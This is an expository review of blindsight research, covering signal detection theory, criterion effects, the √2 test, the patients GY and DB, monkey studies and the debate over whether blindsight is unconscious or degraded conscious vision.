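# Blindsight and graded awareness scales: unconscious vision or degraded conscious vision?

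## What blindsight is and how awareness is measured

Blindsight is the ability of some people with damage to the primary visual cortex to respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. In a typical trial, the patient looks steadily at a point on a screen while a line appears briefly off to one side, in the part of the visual field that the damage has blinded. The experimenter asks whether the line was horizontal or vertical. The patient replies that there was no line, but guesses when pressed for an answer. Over many trials, the guesses are right far more often than the 50% expected by chance. Weiskrantz (1996) reports in *Blindsight revisited* that patients still say afterwards that they are blind in that part of the visual field and were "just guessing".

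There are two ways to interpret that trial. On the first, the patient's brain detects the line and uses it to guide the answer, but the patient experiences nothing. Most researchers think blindsight is unconscious vision of this kind. Brogaard and Gatzia defend this reading in *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception* (2023). They argue that the brain sorts the stimulus into a category, but the patient has no direct access to the result and can use it only when an experimenter forces a guess. On the second reading, the patient has a conscious visual experience so faint and unlike ordinary sight that "no" seems the right answer to the question "did you see it?". The philosopher Ian Phillips argues for this view, the degraded-vision hypothesis, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2020). He thinks patients don't acknowledge the experience because they set a very high threshold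 for saying "yes".

If blindsight is unconscious vision, people can deliberately pick the correct answer using visual information they never experienced, and good performance alone cannot show whether a subject is aware. Phillips cites the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, who argues from blindsight that visual awareness depends on feedback to the primary visual cortex, and others who use it to support theories that tie consciousness to the prefrontal cortex. If blindsight is degraded conscious vision, those arguments lose one of their main supports, and blindsight no longer gives a reason to doubt that someone who can deliberately tell two stimuli apart is conscious of them. The question is hardest to settle for subjects who cannot report what they saw, such as monkeys that can make visual discriminations without a primary visual cortex.

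Some researchers define blindsight in a way that assumes the vision is unconscious. Georgy, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in peri-calcarine cortical thickness in blindsight*, define it by "the absence of conscious awareness". Weiskrantz wrote instead of the absence of *acknowledged* awareness, which is better because it leaves open whether awareness is in fact absent. On his definition, blindsight is an above-chance response to stimuli in a part of the visual field made blind by damage to the primary visual cortex, when the patient denies being aware of them.

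### The blind field

Signals from the eye travel along the optic nerve to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, and from there to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. V1 on each side of the brain handles the opposite half of the visual field for both eyes. Damage to V1 on the left therefore blinds all or part of the right half of the field and leaves the left half intact. This lets an experimenter present the same figure to a patient's blind field and intact field and compare the results.

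Weiskrantz notes that the primate retina sends fibres to ten targets in the brain. The route to V1 is the largest, but the fibres that bypass it still outnumber those of the auditory nerve five to one. Some run to the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, and on through the thalamus to the cortex. A sparse set of cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus also survives the loss of V1 and projects to visual areas beyond it. Ajina, Pestilli and colleagues (2015), in *Human blindsight is mediated by an intact geniculo-extrastriate pathway*, scanned 17 patients with V1 damage and linked blindsight to one such connection, which runs from the lateral geniculate nucleus to hMT+, an area that responds to motion. Visual information therefore has known routes around a missing V1, but anatomy alone does not show whether information arriving by these routes brings any experience with it.

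Not everyone with V1 damage has blindsight, and the evidence available in 1996 suggested that only a minority did. Weiskrantz thought this was most likely because the damage often spreads into neighbouring areas supplied by the routes that bypass V1. He also pointed to the tiring test sessions, in which patients must guess for hours about things they say are not there.

Clinicians map the blind field by perimetry. The patient keeps looking at a central point while small lights flash at known positions, and signals each time they see one. The positions where the patient doesn't respond make up the blind field.

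The most studied blindsight patient, GY, was eight when a traffic accident led to bleeding in his brain. He lost almost all of V1 in the left hemisphere, and with it sight in the right half of his visual field. He later told an interviewer that as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. A small part of his left V1 survived at the occipital pole, the rearmost tip of the brain, which serves the centre of gaze. Georgy and colleagues put the spared vision at 3 to 4 degrees, roughly the width of two thumbs at arm's length. Phillips describes how Stoerig and Barth mapped the visual field of GY's right eye in 2001 with a bright white spot, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, on a dimly lit white background. GY responded to spots near the centre of gaze and along the vertical midline, and consistently reported not seeing the rest.

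Much of the evidence comes from one man, GY, and his results may not hold for a patient who has a stroke at sixty. His brain had decades to reorganise after the accident. The accident spared the visual cortex in his right hemisphere, but Georgy and colleagues found part of it almost 40 percent thicker than they had predicted for a left-handed man of his age. He also has a smaller lesion in the right parietal lobe, and when they wrote, nobody had investigated how it affected his behaviour.

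In perimetry, the patient has to decide whether each flash was visible enough to count as seen, and respond only if it was. The blind field on the chart therefore shows where the patient did not report seeing one kind of stimulus. Results can differ for moving targets. Patients usually detect these more readily than static ones, according to *Motion discrimination in cortically blind patients* (2001), sometimes so readily that it is hard to tell whether they are blind to moving targets at all.

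### Two kinds of question

An experiment on blindsight needs to find out what the patient can do and also what the patient is aware of.

Researchers test ability with forced choice, in which the subject must pick one of the given answers on every trial, guessing if necessary. The answers may describe a single stimulus, such as "horizontal" or "vertical", or give the place or time at which it appeared. In the two-interval version, the stimulus appears in one of two short, consecutive periods, and the subject says "first" or "second". Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz tested GY this way in 1997 with a black disc that flashed three times during one of two 600-millisecond intervals. A subject with no information would be right half the time, so a reliably higher score means that some information about the stimulus influenced the responses.

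Most studies have measured awareness with a binary report, such as "seen" or "not seen", or "aware" or "guessed". Patients can give this report on separate trials or on the same trials as the forced choice. Weiskrantz describes a same-trial version in which GY had four keys. He used two to report the direction in which a spot had moved, and the other two to report whether he had had any experience whatever, however slight. The wording is deliberately broad because a patient may have a vague feeling that something happened but refuse to call it seeing. Such a patient will answer "no" to "did you see it?" but might answer "yes" to "were you aware of anything?" Weiskrantz came to distinguish type 1 blindsight, with no awareness of any kind, from type 2, in which the patient feels that something happened but does not acknowledge seeing it.

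A graded scale has levels between no experience and clear experience, so a patient with a faint impression does not have to report it as one or the other. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) argue in *Seeing without Seeing?* that a binary question can miss weak awareness. They used the Perceptual Awareness Scale, whose four levels are no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear experience and a clear experience.

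### Signal, noise and criterion

The value of a "no" as evidence depends on how people decide to give that answer. Signal detection theory is the standard account of this decision, and both sides of the blindsight dispute use it.

In a simple detection task, a subject watches a dark screen for a faint flash. On each trial the visual system produces an internal response that can be treated as a single number, which is higher when there is more evidence of a flash. This number varies even when the screen stays dark, because neurons fire without a stimulus and attention drifts. Over many trials without a flash, the numbers form a bell curve called the noise distribution. A flash adds to the response, so trials with a flash form a second bell curve with a higher mean, called the signal distribution. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, both curves have the same width. The subject's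 sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0 the curves coincide, and the flash makes no difference to the visual system's response. The curves overlap a great deal at a d′ of 1 and hardly at all at 4.

Where the curves overlap, an internal response of a given strength could have come from a flash or an empty screen. The subject therefore needs a criterion, a strength above which they say "yes" and below which they say "no". A "yes" to a flash is a hit, a "no" to a flash is a miss, and a "yes" to an empty screen is a false alarm. A conservative (high) criterion produces fewer false alarms but more misses, and a liberal (low) one does the opposite. Moving the criterion changes how often the subject says "yes" but doesn't change d′.

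A person's criterion can rise for many reasons that may have nothing to do with what they experience. In *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, an exchange between the philosophers Phillips and Block, Phillips lists under-confidence, low mood and preconceptions about one's own abilities. A person who has lost half the visual field may also keep applying a standard that suited normal sight.

An experimenter needs catch trials, on which nothing appears, to separate sensitivity from criterion. Someone who says "yes" to 80 percent of the flashes may be sensitive to them or may just say "yes" a lot, and the rate of false alarms on catch trials helps distinguish the two. Sensitivity is measured as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The standard yes/no task includes catch trials, although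 Brogaard and Gatzia describe yes/no procedures as having none and conclude that such procedures cannot distinguish low sensitivity from a high criterion. By their own account, the yes/no task that GY performed also included catch trials.

A subject with a d′ of 1.5 and a very conservative criterion would look blind on a perimetry chart. If the noise has a mean of 0 and the signal a mean of 1.5, a criterion of 3.5 is two standard deviations above the average response to a real stimulus. Only about 2 percent of a bell curve lies that far above its mean, so the subject says "yes" to about 2 stimuli in 100. False alarms occur on about 1 in 4,300 catch trials.

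In the two-interval task, the same subject no longer needs a criterion, because the subject can compare the two responses and name the interval with the larger one. The difference between the responses has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of √2, since each response has a variance of 1 and the variances of independent quantities add up. The subject is right whenever the difference is above zero. This happens with probability Φ(1.5/√2), or about 86 percent, where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x standard deviations.

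The same reasoning applies to the line in the opening trial. Suppose that horizontal lines drive one channel in the visual system and vertical lines another, each with a d′ of 1.5. A subject forced to choose picks the orientation whose channel responds more strongly and is again right about 86 percent of the time, even if neither response comes near the level needed for the subject to say that anything was there. Phillips models blindsight with a diagram of this kind.

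GY's criterion was high, though less extreme than the one in the example. Researchers usually measure the criterion, c, from the midpoint between the two curves, so an unbiased subject has a c of 0 and the subject in the example has a c of 2.75. Azzopardi and Cowey, in *Blindsight and visual awareness* (1998), measured GY's criterion in both tasks, and Phillips gives the values as about 2 in yes/no detection and about 0 in the two-interval task. With a d′ of 1.5, a c of 2 would mean a "yes" to roughly 11 stimuli in 100. Yoshida and Isa, in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (2015), point out that merely telling GY to say "yes" if he saw something and otherwise to guess removed his bias towards "no". Azzopardi and Cowey concluded that the shift between tasks was large enough to produce a pattern like blindsight by itself. For static targets, though, GY's sensitivity was also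 higher in the two-interval task, which a high criterion alone does not explain.

The 86 percent figure depends on the √2 rule, which is an assumption about observers. Phillips cautions that the rule may not hold in general, and cites a 2008 review by Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney that found little reason to accept it. Whatever the exact figure, the same signal can lead a patient to deny seeing a stimulus and still guess well about it, so a patient who does both need not have a second, unconscious visual system that does the guessing.

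Brogaard and Gatzia object that two-interval tasks are free of criterion effects, so the worry about a high criterion does not apply to results from those tasks. They are right that the score is free of bias, but it shows only that the patient's visual system carries information about the stimulus, which nobody in this dispute denies. It does not explain why the same patient says "no" when asked whether anything was there.

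The model's scale measures the strength of a response in the nervous system, so it also leaves open whether that response is felt. Someone who believes in degraded vision can add that responses of middling strength are faintly felt, while someone who believes in unconscious vision can add that they are not felt at all, and that one would expect a high criterion from an honest person with nothing to report. Both interpretations fit the same two curves and predict the same 2 and 86 percent. In his exchange with Block, Phillips himself calls it controversial to treat d′ as a fully adequate measure of conscious experience.

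Graded scales also depend on criteria. A four-level scale has three, one at each boundary between levels. Suppose the subject with a d′ of 1.5 places the lowest boundary, between "no experience" and "brief glimpse", one standard deviation above the mean of the noise. This subject, who denied seeing 98 of 100 stimuli when the choice was "yes" or "no", now reports at least a glimpse of 69. The subject also reports a glimpse on 16 of every 100 catch trials, in which the screen is empty. A patient's reports of faint experience are therefore much stronger evidence of experience if the experiment includes catch trials and the patient rarely reports a glimpse on them.

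## The first patients and the near-threshold objection, 1973–1997

Neurologists once assumed that a person who lost V1 on one side of the brain went completely and permanently blind in the opposite half of the visual field. In 1967, however, Humphrey and Weiskrantz reported that Helen, a monkey with damage to the visual cortex on both sides, still blinked at visual stimuli and reached for them, as LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020) recount in *A little history goes a long way*. People may depend on V1 more than monkeys do, but the two species had also taken different tests. Experimenters had to watch what monkeys did, whereas neurologists could ask patients what they saw. *Evidence for perceptual learning with repeated stimulation* describes how researchers began to make the tests more comparable in the 1970s by giving patients forced-choice tests.

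### The first patients

Pöppel, Held and Frost published the first of these tests in 1973. Their patients had damage to the occipital lobe, the part of the brain that contains V1, and said they could see nothing in the affected part of the visual field, according to *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*. The experimenters flashed a light there and told the patients to look towards it. The patients moved their eyes in the right direction but maintained that they were not aware of the light and had responded by chance.

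*Behavioral Consequences and Cortical Reorganization in Homonymous Hemianopia* describes both this study and a much later replication by Fayel and colleagues. In the replication, patients' eye movements into the blind field started later and fell shorter than those of healthy people, but still went towards the light. When the patients had to say whether a light had appeared, they scored at chance. That is weaker evidence of blindness than it sounds, because if half the trials are blank, a patient who always says "no" scores 50 percent whatever their sensitivity.

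In 1974, Weiskrantz, Warrington, Sanders and Marshall described a patient known as DB. Damage to his right V1 had left him blind in the left half of his visual field, where, in Weiskrantz's words, he "reported seeing nothing". *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* summarises the tests. DB was first asked to move his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, and these movements matched its position only weakly. When he reached for the light with a finger instead, the match was very clear, especially for larger stimuli. He also told an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, well above chance, again doing better with larger figures.

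DB denied seeing the lights in both tests, but his eye movements showed little sign that he had detected them, while his reaching was much more accurate. In later studies too, a poor score on one task therefore cannot show that the information is missing from the patient's brain, because another kind of response may reveal it.

DB's denials also had exceptions. The philosopher Matthias Michel and the psychologist Hakwan Lau, replying to Phillips in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, quote Weiskrantz's later remark that DB's performance could sometimes improve "when conditions were arranged to abolish any acknowledged experience whatever". So DB did acknowledge some kind of experience under other conditions, which Weiskrantz would later class as type 2 blindsight. If his scores went up when that experience went away, it can hardly have guided his guesses. But the remark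 concerns only experience that DB acknowledged, so it cannot exclude a fainter one that he did not mention.

### From "not acknowledged" to "absent"

Weiskrantz's definition requires only that the patient does not acknowledge awareness, so a sceptic who used it could accept every result from 1973 and 1974. Many later writers dropped the word "acknowledged". *Rehabilitation of homonymous hemianopia* defines blindsight as the ability to respond to stimuli in the blind field "without visual consciousness". Phillips collects other examples, including Milner's 1998 definition of blindsight as residual visual function "unaccompanied by visual awareness". He thinks these writers tacitly assume that a patient who reports no awareness had none. Weiskrantz sometimes wrote this way too. In 2010 he recalled the discovery of "successful performance without awareness" and compared it to finding a new continent.

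The change of wording affects the main lesson that Weiskrantz drew from his patients. In 1998 he wrote that nobody can tell from performance alone whether a subject is consciously aware of something. Frith, Perry and Lumer concluded the next year that goal-directed behaviour is not a reliable sign of consciousness. Both conclusions depend on awareness being absent. If DB was aware but did not acknowledge it, his scores show only that good performance does not predict what a person will say about their experience, which is a much smaller discovery. To draw the stronger conclusion, a researcher needs a reason to think the patient's "no" was correct.

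### Scattered light, spared cortex and near-threshold vision

In *Is blindsight an effect of scattered light, spared cortex, and near-threshold vision?*, Campion, Latto and Smith (1983) reviewed the literature, ran their own experiments and concluded that the case for blindsight was inadequate. Scattered light and spared cortex would explain patients' correct guesses without the need for a special pathway around V1, and near-threshold vision would explain why a patient who guesses correctly also denies seeing the stimulus.

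Light from a bright target spreads inside the eye and reflects off nearby surfaces, so some of it can land on parts of the retina that serve the intact field. A patient could then use a faint glow on the good side to guess what had happened on the blind side. Campion and colleagues tested this in people who were blind in half of the visual field by varying how much direct and scattered light came from the target. They also tested people with normal sight by placing targets in the natural blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye and the retina has no receptors. Subjects produced good "blindsight" scores when scattered light was their only cue.

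These experiments showed that scattered light can produce such scores, but not that it produced DB's. Scatter also blurs a figure, so it is a better cue to where or when a light appeared than to whether a letter was an X or an O. Later experimenters turned the blind-spot demonstration into a control. If a subject cannot respond to a target inside the natural blind spot of the intact field, scattered light from that target is not enough to guide a response. Yoshida and Isa report that their monkeys, which had lost V1 on one side, could not respond to such targets and so could not have been using stray light.

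DB himself did well with a stimulus that he could not easily have detected from light scattered into his sighted field. In *Can blindsight be superior to 'sighted-sight'?*, Trevethan, Sahraie and Weiskrantz showed him a small patch of faint, fine stripes whose average brightness matched the background, so the patch as a whole added no light to the screen. He reliably detected it in his blind field in a two-interval task, and he detected some stimuli better there than in his sighted field.

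Stray light was still a reasonable worry for the wider literature. *Blindsight in Subjects with Homonymous Visual Field Defects* (1999) reports tests of nine subjects, with stray light and eye movements well controlled. Only one subject had blindsight, in two separate areas of the visual field, and that subject's damage was in the optic radiation, the fibres that lead to V1. Some of the early cases may have been artefacts. But only a minority of patients with V1 damage seem to have blindsight, so a sample of nine could easily contain just one case even if every earlier report was sound.

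The spared-cortex explanation is that part of V1 survived the damage and gives the patient a little ordinary vision. DB's case cannot test this, because metal clips in his brain prevented careful mapping of his lesion. *Have I Been Touched?* cites blindsight in people who have lost a whole cerebral hemisphere and have no V1 left on that side. Yoshida and Isa surgically removed V1 in monkeys and used brain scans to check that the lesion covered the part of the visual field they tested. The monkeys still looked to the correct one of two positions more than 90 percent of the time. Residual vision therefore doesn't require surviving V1 tissue, though it might depend on such tissue in a particular patient. Campion and colleagues had thought it was probably impossible to prove blindsight from behaviour alone, and had asked for independent anatomical evidence of this kind.

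### GY's blind field, one location at a time

By the 1990s the spared-cortex explanation had become more specific, attributing blindsight to small "islands" of undamaged V1. Each island serves only its own part of the visual field, so a patient should do well in a few places and perform at chance everywhere else. Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz (1997) looked for this pattern in GY in *Residual Vision in Multiple Retinal Locations within a Scotoma* (a scotoma is a blind area of the visual field). At each of 15 locations, GY had to say in which of two intervals a black disc had flashed. The experimenters discarded trials on which they detected a rapid eye movement, since GY could have brought the disc into his intact field by looking towards it.

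GY scored significantly above chance at 8 of the 15 locations, and at 3 more when he knew in advance where the disc would appear. With a brighter display and two intervals that were easier to tell apart in time, he stayed at chance at only 2 locations, both in the lower part of the field. His blindsight had gaps, but it covered far more of the field than a few small islands would cover. Maps of this kind can also mislead, because GY could respond well, once he attended to it, to a location where he had seemed completely blind in the first experiment.

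For each location, Kentridge and colleagues listed the number of correct answers out of 100 and the number of trials on which GY reported being aware of something. Phillips cites the study as an example of high scores without reported awareness. Michel and Lau point out that moving the same disc to another location changed how often GY reported awareness, and that these changes did not match the changes in his accuracy. If the same faint experience had produced both the reports and the correct guesses, one would expect them to rise and fall together.

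The two counts are not comparable. The accuracy score comes from a bias-free task, while the number of awareness reports depends on GY's criterion for saying that he was aware. A disc appeared in one of the intervals on every trial, so there were no catch trials to show how often he would have reported awareness of nothing. He may have given fewer reports at some locations because he experienced less there, or because he applied a stricter criterion. Campion and colleagues' point about near-threshold vision was that such results cannot separate these possibilities.

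### Is blindsight just faint vision?

The near-threshold objection is older than blindsight. In 1898 Sidis took reports of "subliminal" perception as evidence of a second self beneath the waking one. Experimenters in this tradition showed people very dim or distant stimuli. The subjects complained that they could not see the stimuli, but guessed their identities well above chance. Eriksen and others later gave a simpler explanation, which Phillips sets out: the subjects saw the stimuli faintly, well enough to beat chance but not well enough to say they had seen anything.

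Campion and colleagues applied the same explanation to patients with V1 damage. They wrote that blindsight amounts to "no more than the effect of using different decision criteria with degraded vision". They argued that ordinary weak vision already explained the results, so researchers should not propose unconscious vision without further evidence. Phillips stresses that they did not claim to have proved that the patients were aware.

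Controls for stray light and scans of the lesion do not rule out near-threshold vision, because a patient might be faintly aware of information that bypasses V1. Azzopardi and Cowey used a more direct test in 1997. If blindsight is ordinary vision near its threshold, GY's answers should follow the same mathematical rules as those of a normal person looking at a faint stimulus, including the rule that relates sensitivity in a yes/no task to sensitivity in a two-interval task.

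### Where the √2 comes from

For the subject with a d′ of 1.5 in yes/no detection, the first response minus the second in the two-interval task averages +1.5 when the stimulus came first and −1.5 when it came second, so the two averages are 3 apart. The standard deviation of this difference is √2, so the averages are 3/√2, or about 2.12, standard deviations apart. This is √2 times the original 1.5.

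In general, the averages lie 2d′ apart and the standard deviation is √2, so

d′(two-interval) = 2d′(yes/no)/√2 = √2 × d′(yes/no).

In the two-interval task, the subject compares a response to the stimulus with a response to an interval without one. This comparison should make d′ √2 times as high as in the yes/no task, even though the subject sees no better. An experimenter can divide the two-interval d′ by √2 and check whether it matches the yes/no d′. A conservative criterion alone cannot explain a mismatch, because it doesn't change d′.

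That last step is safe only if d′ is measured properly. The usual formula takes one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, and assumes that the signal and noise curves have the same width. Suppose the signal curve is one and a half times as wide as the noise curve, with a mean of 1.5. The formula then gives a d′ of 1.25 when a subject's criterion is 0.75 and a d′ of 2 when it is 3, even though the subject's vision hasn't changed. When a criterion is as far from neutral as GY's, the formula alone could produce a difference between the tasks.

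The remedy is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The experimenter collects answers at several criteria, from strict to lax, for example by asking how sure the subject is, and plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each. The whole curve describes the subject's sensitivity without assuming equal widths. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen response to a stimulus is stronger than a randomly chosen response to a blank. An unbiased subject in the two-interval task is right exactly when the stimulus produces the stronger response, so the area under the yes/no curve predicts two-interval accuracy.

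The relation has not always held. Phillips points out that Nachmias, the first to investigate it, found a clear discrepancy in people with normal vision in 1981. Michel and Lau reply that some reported failures may have occurred because experimenters assumed equal widths instead of measuring a full ROC curve. Either way, a mismatch in one patient means little unless the relation holds for people with normal vision on the same test.

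### What Azzopardi and Cowey found

Azzopardi and Cowey measured full ROC curves and compared GY with people who had normal vision. The √2 relation held for the control subjects and, according to Michel and Lau, in GY's intact field. It failed for static targets in his blind field, where his sensitivity in the two-interval task was significantly higher than predicted from his yes/no sensitivity.

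Their 1998 study added moving targets. For these, GY's sensitivities in the two tasks agreed in the blind field too, and only his criterion differed. Azzopardi and Cowey concluded that blindsight for moving stimuli looked like nothing more than a patient using different criteria in different tests. Campion and colleagues were therefore right, but only about this part of GY's blindsight. The part that behaves like ordinary faint vision is also where blindsight patients most often report some awareness.

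Many researchers reject the near-threshold objection because of the result for static targets. The objection attributes the difference between GY's denials and his guesses to a change of criterion, which should leave the √2 relation intact. The relation held for the controls and for GY's perception of motion, but not for static targets in his blind field. With those targets, he seemed to have information that he could use to choose between intervals but not to say whether a target had appeared. According to *The nature of blindsight* (2022), some researchers also concluded that information available only for the forced choice is not conscious.

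The first conclusion is much better supported than the second. The data show that GY responded to static targets differently from people with normal vision, but damage to V1 could make vision abnormal without making it unconscious. GY's yes/no sensitivity for static targets was above zero, so his answers carried some information about whether a target was there. If being able to detect a target is a sign of being aware of it, GY showed that sign, though more weakly than his guesses would suggest.

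### The same gap in monkeys

Yoshida and Isa found a similar mismatch in their two monkeys, T and A. A spot of light appeared at one of two positions, and the monkey earned juice by looking at it. The yes/no version added trials with no spot, on which the monkey earned juice by keeping its eyes still. They ran both versions in the same session with the same spots. For comparison, they showed very faint spots to the intact field, which made the monkeys' normal vision about as unreliable as vision in the blind field.

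They first used a monkey's forced-choice score to work out how many spots it should find in the yes/no task. Monkey T scored 93.8 percent in the forced choice. It would get that score if it detected 87.6 percent of the spots and guessed on the rest, because half of the guesses would be right. It should therefore have found about 87.6 percent of the spots in the yes/no task as well.

| Monkey and stimulus | Correct in forced choice | Spots it should find in yes/no | Spots it found in yes/no |
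|---|---|---|---|
| T, blind field | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
| A, blind field | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
| T, faint spot in intact field | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| A, faint spot in intact field | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

With faint spots in the intact field, both monkeys did about as well as expected. In the blind field, they behaved on many trials as if there was no spot, although they could nearly always find it when they had to choose. Yoshida and Isa then varied how often a spot appeared, which biased the monkeys towards "yes" or "no", and plotted ROC curves. The signal and noise distributions had different widths, so they used a measure of sensitivity that allows for this and divided the forced-choice figure by √2. In the blind field, forced-choice sensitivity was still significantly higher than yes-no sensitivity in both animals, but the two did not differ significantly for faint spots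 in the intact field.

In the blind field, both monkeys were biased towards moving their eyes, which counted as a "yes", although the bias was statistically significant in only one of them. A conservative criterion therefore cannot explain why they missed so many spots. This evidence is useful because GY had a strong bias towards "no", which makes it harder to tell which of his results come from the bias. However, the monkeys answered "yes" to try to earn juice, so their "yes" may not mean what GY meant when he said that he was aware of something.

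Yoshida and Isa say they cannot decide whether the monkeys were guessing without awareness or had a feeling that something was happening. They speculate that the monkeys may have had no awareness at all, because the mismatch in GY occurred only with static stimuli and their own spots were static. They also describe GY as a patient whose visual experience "was completely abolished". The √2 test was supposed to support that conclusion, but GY's results do not establish it.

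### An unstable criterion

Azzopardi and Cowey themselves suggested in 2001 how a single signal could produce the mismatch. Calculating sensitivity requires assuming that a subject keeps roughly the same criterion across trials. If GY's criterion varied, he might say "no" to a fairly strong response on one trial and "yes" to a weaker one on another. His answers would then match the stimulus less closely, and his yes/no sensitivity would look lower than it was.

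The effect can be large. Suppose a subject has a true d′ of 1.5 and a criterion that varies between trials with a standard deviation of 1. The answers are distributed as if the criterion were fixed and each response had extra noise. The standard deviation of the responses rises from 1 to √2, and the measured d′ falls to 1.5/√2, or about 1.06. The two-interval task is unaffected because the subject compares two responses, so sensitivity stays at 2.12. The two-interval figure is now twice the yes/no figure instead of 1.41 times it, even though both tasks use the same signal. A full ROC curve does not solve the problem, since a varying criterion lowers the whole curve.

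There is some evidence that this happened. Phillips reports that Azzopardi and Cowey found GY's answers depended on earlier trials, as they would if his criterion were drifting. The same mechanism might account for the monkeys' results, since Yoshida and Isa's analysis corrects for a biased criterion but not for an unstable one. This account would also have to explain why GY's criterion was unstable for static targets but steady for moving ones. Phillips disagrees with Michel and Lau about whether a lack of conscious experience made it unstable.

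## Reports of weak experience and the scale built to record them, 1995–2006

The √2 test uses answers such as "yes" and "first interval", which leave out most of what a patient might say about an experience. Some of the early patients said more when researchers asked. Phillips recounts that DB, in 1974, had a "feeling" that a line pointed one way or the other, and that an O felt "smooth" and an X "jagged". When he had to tell red from green, he answered "green" if he had a stronger feeling that something was there and "red" if he felt there was nothing. GY later described the opposite, a stronger feeling for red. Both men could have answered from the strength of the feeling alone, without experiencing any colour.

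EY, another early patient of Weiskrantz's, could reach for a light in his blind field but said that it looked "like nothing at all". He had an impression that something was there, and was struck more by its location than by what it was.

GY's descriptions varied from one study to the next. In 1980 he described a flashed target as a dark shadow, and sometimes described a brighter one as a localised bright flash. In 1993 he told researchers that he saw movement. By 1998 he often spoke of a "feeling" that something had happened, and Phillips cites ffytche and Zeki's remark that GY had only recently begun to use this word. But he still used visual language, comparing moving stimuli to a black shadow on a black background in 1998 and to a mouse under a blanket in 2001. His experience may have changed over the years, or he may have picked up the word "feeling" from the researchers who tested him.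 He was also describing different stimuli each time, which alone could explain some of the variation. *Visual experience and blindsight*, a methodological review, describes the literature's remarks on remaining experience as "often contradictory".

### Two types of trial

*Parameters affecting conscious versus unconscious visual discrimination* (Weiskrantz, Barbur and Sahraie, 1995) described some patients' awareness of fast movement or sudden changes of light as "contentless", a feeling, short of normal seeing, that something is happening. Weiskrantz assigned this awareness to type 2 blindsight. Type 1 and type 2 are two ways in which one patient can respond, sometimes to the same stimulus, though Phillips points out that many readers mistake them for two kinds of patient.

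GY showed both type 1 blindsight, without reported awareness, and type 2, with it, when Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz told him in advance where the black disc would flash. At two positions he picked the correct interval on 98 and 97 percent of trials, but reported awareness on only 65 and 62 percent. Even if all his errors had fallen on trials without reported awareness, he would have been right on 94 percent of those trials at the first position and 92 percent at the second. He was therefore nearly as accurate on type 1 trials as on type 2 trials.

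A single signal would also produce these figures, although they look like strong evidence for unconscious vision. A score of 98 percent in a two-interval task corresponds to a d′ of about 2.9. If GY reported awareness only when the signal exceeded 2.5, he would report it on about 65 percent of trials and be right on about 95 percent of the rest. A signal of 2 is too weak for him to report awareness but still much stronger than the signal in most empty intervals. On this model, the signal on a type 1 trial fell just short of the criterion.

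Weiskrantz held that type 2 blindsight involves awareness but never seeing. ffytche and Zeki complained that this changed the criteria for blindsight. Their complaint was reasonable, because a patient's report of awareness in the blind field would once have counted against the claim that blindsight is unconscious, but the new category made it a second form of blindsight. The category still excludes patients who report real seeing in the blind field. GY said in 1997 that he was "seeing a lot", so Weiskrantz's position depends on not taking that remark literally.

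### Discrimination without awareness, and awareness without discrimination

In *The Riddoch syndrome*, Zeki and ffytche (1998) showed GY moving stimuli of varying contrast. On every trial, he said which of two directions the stimulus had moved in and whether he had been aware of it, and they compared his reports of awareness with his accuracy. The title refers to George Riddoch, who described patients after the First World War who were conscious of movement in otherwise blind parts of the visual field. Zeki and ffytche also devised a rating scale to capture GY's vague feeling that something was happening. Overgaard and colleagues observe that this feeling did not fit a division into clearly conscious and unconscious.

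GY's accuracy rose and fell with his awareness. Phillips reproduces a graph of the results in which each point represents a block of 50 trials. A line shows the expected scores if GY was right whenever he was aware and guessed on the other trials. For example, if he reported awareness on 20 of the 50 trials, he should get those 20 right and half of the other 30, for a total of 35. In most blocks, GY either reported no awareness and scored at chance, or reported awareness and scored above chance.

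In one cluster of blocks, GY reported no awareness but still scored well above chance. Zeki and ffytche named this agnosopsia, or discrimination without awareness. With 50 trials and two directions, someone guessing would get 33 or more right less than 2 percent of the time, so luck is a poor explanation for a whole cluster of high scores. Azzopardi and Cowey suggested that GY had become bored and stopped bothering to report awareness. That is possible, since "unaware" is an easy default, but he would still have had to judge the direction carefully, and there is no evidence in the scores that this happened.

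In the opposite case, gnosanopsia, GY was aware of a stimulus but could not say which way it had moved. Zeki and ffytche took both cases as evidence that damage to V1 can separate awareness from discrimination. But people with normal sight can also notice that something moved without seeing which way, because detecting movement takes less information than identifying its direction. Gnosanopsia therefore doesn't require a separate system for awareness.

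Brain scans gave the distinction some support. Activity in V5, part of the motion area hMT+, was stronger when GY was aware without discriminating than when he discriminated without being aware. This difference would be surprising if his reports of awareness had been arbitrary. The weaker response in the unaware blocks could mean that he had no experience or very little.

At low contrast, GY remarked that his awareness score ought to be "minus one or minus two". Phillips argues that nobody can be more or less unaware, so GY must have been describing very dim awareness as unawareness. But GY may have used the negative numbers to mean that he was especially sure there had been nothing, in which case the remark would not be evidence for or against faint experience.

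### "See" and "aware"

Changing one word in the instructions could change the measured size of a patient's blind field. Weiskrantz reported in 1980 that EY was densely blind on a perimetry test when asked whether he saw a light, but that his visual field was "practically full" when he was asked only whether he was aware of something. In 2001, Stoerig and Barth tried both instructions on GY with the same bright white spots. When told to press a key if he saw something, GY produced the nearly empty map of his blind field described earlier. When told to press it if he was aware of something, he responded in substantial regions of the blind field, though not in all of it.

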